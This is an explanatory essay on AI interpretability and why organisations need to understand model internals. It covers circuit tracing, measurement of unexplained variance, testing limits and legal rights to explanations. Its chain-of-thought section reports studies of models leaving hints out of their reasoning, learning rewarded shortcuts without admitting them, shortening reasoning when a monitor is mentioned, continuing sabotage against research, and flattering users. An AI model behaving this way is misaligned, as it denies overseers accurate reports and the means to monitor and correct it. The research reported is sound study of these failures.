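# Why organisations need to understand how AI models reach their outputs, and how to find what remains unexplained

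## What does it mean to say that a model's output is explained?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a trained model gets from its input to its output. The field exists because neural networks are built differently from ordinary software. A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program, so anyone with the source code can in principle look up why it did what it did. The developers of a neural network don't write its rules. They choose an architecture, which fixes the kinds of arithmetic the network can do, and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the parameters) until the network does well on a large body of examples. They can inspect every parameter, but reading the parameters does not show what the network has learned to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of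 the field, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". It uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

### One prompt, followed through a model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces much of the computation that leads from the prompt to this answer.

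The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so a running total builds up at each token's position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer is an activation. Layers have two kinds of components, attention and multi-layer perceptrons. Attention moves information between positions, so information about "Dallas" can reach the final "is", where the model has to produce its next word. A multi-layer perceptron works on the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token that might come next.

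An activation can contain thousands of numbers, and a single one rarely means anything alone. Researchers generally suspect that this is because models represent more concepts than they have individual units, so the concepts have to overlap, which is called superposition. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the model that represent something recognisable. They typically do this by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each activation from a few features. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method with 30 million features, and labelled the ones that mattered by reading the texts on which they were active.

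On the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to push the model towards saying "Austin". The model also used a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The swap is the most persuasive evidence, because an account that was merely plausible would have given no reason to expect "Sacramento".

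Nothing in the model's output mentioned Texas. A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, in text called a chain of thought. This text would then include "Dallas is in Texas", which the model would take as input for the words that follow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives reasons for caution about treating a chain of thought as the explanation, even though it is easy to read. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal features that matched its written steps. When it had to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation of which they found no trace inside the model. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

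*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this kind of tracing: activations encode the variables of a computation as features, layers combine features in structured circuits, and the circuits together form algorithms that people can at least partly understand. The Dallas example fits these assumptions, but some of what a model does may not.

### An output, a mechanism, a justification

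Lindsey and colleagues explained a single output in the Dallas example. Their diagram, an attribution graph, holds only for that prompt. It takes the model's attention patterns as given and contains error nodes, which are placeholders for whatever the features failed to rebuild. The attention patterns and error nodes both change from prompt to prompt. The researchers say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. Anthropic estimates that understanding the result takes a few hours of work, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

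An explanation of a general mechanism is a stronger claim because it covers a whole class of inputs, including ones that nobody has examined. The same researchers offer such an explanation for invented answers. They argue that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a circuit that makes the model decline to answer is on by default, and features for familiar names switch it off. If they are right, invented answers should occur when the model recognises a name but has no other information about it, and they did find errors of this kind. An explanation of the Dallas prompt could only have predicted how the model handles that prompt and very similar ones.

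A person whom a bank has refused a loan wants a justification instead, meaning reasons that she can check, dispute or act on. Some laws entitle her to these reasons. A justification can be sound without describing what the model did. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described carrying the one, as taught at school. That method justifies the answer, but Claude's account of having used it was false. The mismatch is harmless in addition, but a loan applicant could be given a plausible reason about her income when the model's output depended on her postcode.

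The standard vocabulary does little to separate these. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation (the "how"), and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose (the "why"). NIST is revising the framework, so this wording may change. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models call their work interpretability, although most of it is explainability by NIST's definitions. Physicists have a third usage, in which interpretability concerns a model's inner workings and explainability concerns connecting those workings to what the science already knows (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*,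 2026). A compliance officer and an engineer can therefore agree that a model is "interpretable" but mean different things.

The narrower term, mechanistic interpretability, is also used loosely. Barez and colleagues apply it to work that examines a model's internals and supports its causal claims with interventions such as the Texas swap. They warn that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism that produces it.

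### What can be left unexplained

When people say that part of a model is unexplained, they may mean activations that cannot be reconstructed from a description, computation whose steps nobody has traced, or behaviour that nobody predicted. People confuse these meanings, so progress on one can look like progress on all three.

The Dallas graph has error nodes, so the features did not fully rebuild the activations. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model moved information from one word to another. Yet the researchers correctly predicted the effect of swapping Texas for California. In the addition example, anyone who can add could predict that a competent model would answer 95, long before anybody had traced how it did so. Rebuilding the activations perfectly would not be enough to explain how either, because a "description" that simply copies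 out every number in an activation rebuilds it exactly without explaining any step of the computation.

A model can behave in ways nobody predicted even when its explanation has no other gaps. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an image classifier whose training pictures contain only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use colour alone. If it does, it will label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Suppose this classifier reduces each picture to one number for darkness and compares that number with a threshold. The number fully describes its internal state, so there is no reconstruction error, and the whole computation is a single traced step. A team with this explanation could predict the error, but would still be surprised by it if they had never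 thought to ask about white dogs.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a tool that describes activations in ordinary text. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They found the source of the behaviour even though the descriptions only partly captured the activations.

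### Measuring what a description misses

How large a part is something they could measure. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction from a description, and x̄ is the mean activation. The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The top of the fraction is the total squared reconstruction error, and the bottom is the total squared error from guessing the mean every time. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

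Suppose we have three activations from a model, each made up of two numbers, and their mean is (20, 3). If a description of an activation keeps only the first number, anyone rebuilding the activation from it fills in the average, 3, for the second.

| Activation | Rebuilt version | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | (10, 3) | 1 | 101 |
| (20, 5) | (20, 3) | 4 | 4 |
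| (30, 2) | (30, 3) | 1 | 101 |
| Total | | 6 | 206 |

The FVE is 1 − 6/206, or about 0.97, which is high even though the description contains no information about the second number. Scored on that number alone, its FVE would be 1 − 6/6 = 0. Another description gives (13, 2), (20, 5) and (27, 2), which is exactly right on the second number and slightly off on the first. Its squared errors add up to 18, so its FVE is lower, about 0.91. If the model's answer depends on the second number, this description is more useful despite its lower score.

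This happens in real models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a few abnormally large values can put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along a single direction. The paper's sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The paper also gives a correction. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost exactly, the unexplained fraction of everything else is roughly the overall unexplained fraction divided by (1 − w). In the toy example, w is 200/206 and the correction gives 1, which means that everything outside the first number is missing. For Qwen, the overall score understated the error outside the dominant direction by a factor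 of about 890.

Some researchers compute "explained variance" without subtracting the mean. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), for example, divides by the squared length of the activations themselves. In the toy example, that denominator would be 1,433, and guessing the mean every time would score 0.86 instead of 0. Comparing two papers' figures therefore requires checking what each paper divided by.

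Even when computed well, FVE measures only how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original numerically, and a small error may still affect something the model needs. One way to test for this is to put the rebuilt activation back into the model and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token. *SharedSAE* (2026) scores this on a scale similar to FVE's, where 1 means the predictions are as good as with the original activation and 0 means they are no better than with the mean activation. If the model's prediction loss is 3 with the original activation, 8 with the mean and 3.5 with the rebuilt version, the score is (8 − 3.5) ÷ (8 − 3), or 0.9.

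### Known and unknown unknowns

Behaviour that nobody predicted has no such score, because nobody can count surprises that have not happened yet. But *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of error in predictive models, borrowing its terms from a remark by the former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. A known unknown is a case the model gets wrong with low confidence, while an unknown unknown is one it gets wrong with high confidence, like the white dog.

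A team can find known unknowns by giving human reviewers the outputs a model is least confident about, but this steers the reviewers away from confident mistakes. Random checks do little better when the cases that matter are rare. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a filter for hate speech, which they put at under 0.1% of web pages. If the filter is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page it missed, and they would also find around 1,000 harmless pages it had wrongly flagged.

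The same paper also contains a wider idea, which covers any kind of hate speech that the filter's builders never considered, whatever the model's confidence. Hatred of dwarves was one real case. The two meanings often coincide, but when a language model confidently invents a reference, the error fits only the narrower meaning, because every tester now expects it. Confidence is also hard to define for language models, because they assign probabilities to the next token and not to the truth of a paragraph. The wider meaning is therefore more useful for them. It defines an unknown unknown as a failure or a mechanism that the people responsible have not thought to look for. Whether something counts depends on who is looking and when, so the Russian replies stopped being an unknown unknown as soon as somebody noticed them.

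That definition includes mechanisms because a model's output can look ordinary and give readers no reason to suspect the mechanism behind it. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet and set out to show that it did not plan ahead. But they found that features for the closing word, "rabbit", were active before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead.

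## Why should an organisation know how its model reaches its outputs?

One reason for an organisation to know how its AI model reaches its outputs is that testing the outputs alone can miss problems. In such testing, the organisation runs the model on many examples, counts the mistakes and goes ahead if there are few enough. People judge most tools this way, and it takes far less work than tracing a model's computation.

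### What a clean test result establishes

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of the requests it receives. If a team tests it on n requests drawn at random, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the team does see none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would have made such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

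The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the model then handles a million requests a day, the true number of failures may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 300 a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the team would need three million tests without a failure. A single failure among the original 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/10,000, or 470 failures a day.

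Whether an organisation needs to know how its model reaches its outputs depends on how much harm a failure would do. An email assistant that chooses a clumsy phrase 300 times a day is a nuisance, but if it sent 300 confidential files to the wrong people, its owner would probably face legal action.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but a team may well produce 10,000 tests by writing 100 scenarios and rewording each 100 times. If the model handles all the rewordings of a scenario alike, the team has learned no more than it would from 100 tests. The bound is then 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

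A more serious assumption is that real requests resemble the tests. Suppose 1% of requests don't, perhaps because customers have started pasting in contracts in a language nobody tested. The overall failure rate is then 0.99a + 0.01b, where a is the failure rate on familiar requests and b is the rate on the new ones. The tests only limit a, to less than 0.03%, so b could be as high as 100%. The worst case is about 10,300 failures a day, and 10,000 of those would remain possible however many times the team ran the old tests.

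Attackers make this worse because they search for requests that make the model fail. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schonberger and Marco, 2026) criticises oversight that relies on benchmarks for this reason. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic has given little indication of how much detecting a test changes its models' behaviour.

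Understanding how a model produces its outputs gives a team grounds to predict how it will handle requests they have not tried. If Lindsey and colleagues are right that Claude 3.5 Haiku invents answers when it recognises a name but has little other information about the person, testers should focus on minor public figures rather than random questions. The team still has to run those tests, because the evidence for this mechanism comes from a limited number of experiments.

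In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) objects that doctors can judge an AI system by evidence that it works, without knowing how it reaches its outputs. He points out that they already judge drugs this way. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood.

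This is a good argument for a fixed model with one narrow job. A hospital can run a randomised trial of a system that reads mammograms, and a convincing trial would be more useful than a diagram of the system's circuits. But a drug trial tests one molecule for one condition, and the molecule stays the same for decades. A general-purpose language model receives requests of every kind, and its developer may replace it within months. Unlike a pill, a model may also detect that it is being tested. Medicine also uses mechanisms when it knows them. Pharmacologists who know which enzyme breaks down a drug can predict a dangerous interaction with another drug that blocks the enzyme, before any patient has taken both.

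### Right answers for the wrong reason

The best-known example of a model that passed its tests and was still dangerous comes from a US research project in the 1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

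*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes another system, trained on the same data, that produced rules people could read. One rule gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and worried that it had learned others they couldn't see. They rejected it in favour of the less accurate logistic regression.

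More testing on the hospitals' records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records did survive more often. The model predicted outcomes correctly under the existing treatment, but the hospital wanted to know what would happen if it changed that treatment.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report a different failure in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from a third, the Indiana University network.

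The researchers suspected that the network was using the source of an image as a clue. They found that a network could identify which of the two institutions had taken an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. They also calculated that a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have an AUC of 0.861, so knowing the hospital was enough to produce a respectable-looking score.

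They then varied the training data to test whether this clue affected the network's scores. When they chose images so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network scored better on new images from those institutions than it did after training on balanced data, but no better on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used an image's hospital of origin to predict pneumonia when that improved its score, although other differences between the hospitals may also have contributed to the original drop.

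A trial at a third hospital was enough to reveal that something was wrong with the X-ray network, without anyone looking inside it. The same trial might not have revealed the flaw in the pneumonia model, because other hospitals probably also gave asthma patients extra care. That flaw was found because it appeared in a readable rule and a doctor knew why the rule was dangerous.

Language models raise the same question when they do well on tasks whose answers may be in their training data. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that these models appear good at predicting the shapes of proteins because they recall the answers. A laboratory that wants the shape of a protein unlike any in the training data would need to know whether this is true, and an average score on familiar proteins wouldn't show that.

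### Whether to use a simpler model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she traced this view to her work on New York's power grid. The electricity company's records were messy, and some dated back to the 1880s. An opaque model trained on them recommended repairs that made no sense. Rudin switched to very simple models. The company's engineers could read these, and began to point out errors in both the models and the data. The simple models became more accurate than any of the opaque ones had been.

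Rudin also argues mathematically that a simple model may predict about as well as a complicated one. Whether a borrower repays a loan depends partly on things that no application form records, such as a later illness. This noise limits how well any model can predict and makes it hard to distinguish complicated rules from simple ones using the available data. Many different models therefore do about equally well. Rudin calls them the Rashomon set, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of an event. If the set is large, it is likely to contain simple models. She and her collaborators have proved results of this kind under fairly general conditions.

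The pneumonia data support her view. Caruana and colleagues used the records of about 14,000 patients to train a model that adds up a separate score for each characteristic, such as age or asthma, and for some pairs of characteristics. Doctors can view each score as a graph. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees and is very hard to read. The readable model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the doctors could see it and could delete or redraw that one graph without changing the rest of the model.

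Rudin warns that a variable that matters a great deal in one good model may not matter at all in another that predicts equally well. An after-the-fact explanation of a lender's model can therefore accurately describe how the model scores people and still be a poor guide to why people default.

Her argument is strongest for data that fits in a table, and for outcomes that nobody can predict very well. It applies much less to an organisation that needs a model to summarise contracts or write software, since nobody has found a short set of rules that can do either. Some organisations can split the work. A language model could extract an applicant's income from documents, and a simple model could make the loan decision. Staff could then check the income against the documents and give the applicant the real reasons for the decision, although the language model might still misread a payslip for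 reasons nobody understands. An organisation has little reason to use an opaque model and then try to explain it when a readable one works just as well.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Most leading language models now write a chain of thought before they answer, so an organisation might hope to learn how its model works by reading that text. Researchers have tested whether this is reliable by giving a model a hint, then checking whether the hint changes its answer and whether the model mentions the hint in what it writes.

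In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that hinted at an answer. In one version, they arranged the example questions so that the right answer was always option A. In another, they added a remark that the user thought a particular option was correct. When the hints pointed to wrong answers, average accuracy across 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read for answers that matched the hints, only one mentioned the hint. The others gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong answer.

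Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the experiment on two later models that were trained specifically to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in six environments that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer marked by a hint. The models learned to take this shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

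A defender of written reasoning can reply that these hints were easy to use. A model can pick the option a user suggested without writing anything down, but it may need the text as working memory for a long calculation. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument. If a harmful plan is too complicated for the model to carry out without writing it down, a monitor (a person or a second model that reads the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour) has a good chance of seeing it.

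How much protection this gives depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that is increasing. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested models that had to answer maths problems immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when its prompt also contained filler, such as a row of numbers. The filler carried no information about the problem, so the extra tokens probably helped by giving the model more positions at which to compute. Someone reading the text would have seen the filler but not the computation. Models from before 2024 gained nothing from filler.

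Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the same ability more broadly. Redwood describes its estimates as a lower bound, because forcing a reasoning model to give short answers may make it perform worse. It also warns against reading the estimates as evidence of concealment. They measure how much reasoning a model could plausibly do without writing it out, and some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

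The change became a practical matter in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests, Astra's written reasoning gave monitors much less information than that of earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding that Astra had "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the tests described in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

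Astra is also better at deliberately shaping its reasoning. Forkast reports a score of 60.9% for this, up from 16.1% for Sol. The outlet presents the rise as an improvement, but it is bad news for anyone who relies on a monitor, because a model that can control what it writes can also leave things out. Forkast links Astra's opacity to a design called recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. More of the computation then happens without being recorded in text. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review of the release, cautions that some commentators have read too much into this design. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing".

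Some results from the same tests are reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no sign that the model hides coded messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the evidence that it evades monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to. Astra was also less likely than Sol overall to break security and safety restrictions.

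Anthropic found that a model's actions can depart from its written reasoning even without such an instruction. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* summarises a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, received the record of a task that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its actions were much more likely than the older models' to depart from its written reasoning. The situation was artificial and the rates are low, but a monitor would be most useful in these cases.

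An organisation should still read its model's reasoning. If the text contains a plan to delete the audit logs, somebody should act on it. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, and it gets weaker as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

### Repairing a model after an incident

Banks have long dealt with models that go wrong. A value-at-risk model estimates a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in a hundred. The bank backtests the model by counting how often real losses exceeded the estimate. Over 250 trading days this should happen two or three times, so if it happens ten times, the model probably has a fault. *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, a comment article in the trade publication Risk.net by a former chief regulator, describes how the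 bank's risk managers then trace the fault to a component, such as market data that nobody has updated, and fix that component.

A language model has no comparable parts list. The article therefore recommends that governance focus on outcomes that people can act on rather than on interpretability. This is the most practical objection to the argument, because after an incident an organisation can go back to an earlier version, block a type of request or require a person to approve each action, all without understanding the model.

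In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traces the behaviour to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI found a cause it could act on by reviewing its own training decisions, and did not need to trace the flattery through the model's layers. But the case also counts against relying on outcomes. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users, although some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

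An organisation chooses a fix based on what it believes caused the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, its developers could have added a filter that forced replies into English. This would have hidden the symptom but left the mismatched training examples in place, and the same false assumption about users might still have shaped the model's English replies. Once the researchers found the faulty data, they knew what to correct and could look for similar errors elsewhere.

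Managing by outcomes works well when failures show up quickly, do limited damage and are of a kind that somebody measures. A value-at-risk model meets these conditions, because every trading day brings a new result. The pneumonia model did not meet them, because its historical outcomes were excellent and its fault would have shown up only when patients whom the hospital had sent home died.

### Amodei's deadline

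In his influential April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes many of the risks of AI to the fact that nobody can see how the models work. Developers can't rule out harmful behaviour that they can't predict. They can find jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's safeguards, only by trying them. And a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, since a deceptive model would behave well when questioned. Amodei compares relying on that behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

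Amodei's long-term aim is a kind of brain scan for AI models that would reveal a wide range of problems before release. He wants developers to use the scan as a test that the model isn't trained to pass. If they trained a model to produce good-looking scans, it might learn to do so while keeping the underlying fault, and the scan would no longer be an independent check. Repeatedly adjusting the training in response to scan results would cause the same problem more slowly. This is in some tension with the argument from repair, because each time a developer uses an internal reading to guide a fix, that reading becomes less useful as a test.

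In the essay, Amodei set a goal for Anthropic that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Separately, he bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that both might come too late, because he thought AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

As of December 2026, the published evidence falls well short of the goal for 2027. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where its interpretability team publishes, still opened with the remark about AI models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The tools have improved since then and have helped solve some real cases, such as the Russian replies. But they describe activations incompletely, and the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding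 AI could help make it safer* (2026) reports that Barez and colleagues don't regard understanding a model as a solution to safety on its own. The goal is also hard to check because it refers to "most model problems", and nobody knows how many there are. Researchers can get around this only by planting problems themselves and counting how many an investigator finds. Amodei mentions an early experiment of this kind, in which several teams found the planted flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools.

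Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that the goal is reachable. They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that such systems often can't be reduced to a few mechanisms that a person could hold in mind. A model's behaviour may depend on the combined effect of very many weak influences, and any explanation short enough to understand would leave most of them out. They also point to years of promising methods that showed less than their inventors had hoped. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards more pragmatic work.

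This is a strong argument against expecting a complete account of a large model, and against any safety plan that needs one. It is a much weaker argument against seeking partial knowledge, which is what most of the cases above depended on. A single rule about asthma was enough to keep a dangerous model out of hospitals. Hendrycks and Hiscott still want developers to look inside models, but they would rather study broad patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, much as a meteorologist studies storms without following each molecule. They disagree with Amodei largely about the level at which a useful explanation exists.

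*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that US government agencies count a lack of understanding against a system when they compare options, especially for high-stakes uses. An agency could still buy an opaque model, but only if it were better than the alternatives by enough to justify the risk. The memo accepts that interpretability is difficult and that safety also requires testing and other controls. It also concedes that there is no agreed way yet to rank systems by how well people understand them, so for now agencies would have to judge how much a lack of understanding should count.

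## What do laws and regulators ask for, and what do they accept when a model cannot be explained?

Some of the main rules on AI in the European Union and the United States give people a right to reasons for decisions about them, and others call for documents, tests or human supervision. None of them requires an organisation to know how its model computes an output.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it calls for |
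|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | In force | Reasons for one decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In force | Reasons for one refusal |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Not postponed, but its present effect is unclear | Reasons for one decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Documentation and human oversight |
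| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Documentation and testing |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published safety framework and incident reports |
| US guidance on banks' model risk | Replaced in April 2026, not enforceable | Validation and documentation, but not for generative AI |

### Reasons for one decision

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer poorly. The customer asked how the agency had arrived at the rating, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, as case C-203/22. The court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The ruling's central passage, quoted by the German data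 protection blog datenschutz notizen, entitles the person to an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, notes that people must also be able to tell which of their personal data the system used.

Because of the word "actually", a plausible justification is not enough. If a refusal depended on the applicant's postcode, a lender that blames their income has broken the rule. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring knowledge of the mechanism. But the judges held that a complicated formula would be too hard for the person to follow, and suggested that a company might instead say how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company also does not have to give the customer its algorithm. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that an authority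 or court can examine the trade secrets and weigh the competing interests.

US lenders have a similar duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, either at once or on request. Regulation B, which implements the act, does not let the lender say only that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough. The rules make no exception for models that the lender can't explain.

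Lenders with conventional scoring models have tools for producing such reasons. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes several. A counterfactual explanation finds the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the result, such as 15% less debt. Another method, SHAP, takes the difference between an applicant's result and the average result and assigns a share of it to each input.

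Suppose a model refuses 10% of applicants on average. Knowing only one applicant's income raises the chance of refusal to 20%, knowing only their debt raises it to 30%, and knowing both raises it to 60%. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after debt, so SHAP gives it the average, 20. Debt adds 20 points or 40, so it gets 30. The two shares add up to the 50-point rise from 10% to 60%.

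This method is much harder to apply to a language model that reads an applicant's letters and payslips. Two inputs have four combinations, but each further input doubles the number, and every word of a letter could count as an input. Software can estimate the shares from a sample of combinations, but a score for each word does not give an applicant a reason they can act on.

Counterfactuals work better. The bank can change the income figure in the documents and run the model again. It needs to run the model many times at each income because a language model's output is partly random. If the model refuses in 90 runs out of 100 at the real income and in 20 out of 100 at a higher one, income clearly affected the decision. This test requires no access to the model's internals, but the bank won't learn whether the postcode also mattered unless somebody thinks to vary that too.

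The other methods are not yet a substitute, because attribution graphs take too much work for a bank to produce one for every refusal, and a chain of thought may leave out what drove the answer. A lender can therefore give a tested reason for a language model's decision, but cannot reliably show that it was the main reason.

The EU AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page (consolidated text of July 2026). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring.

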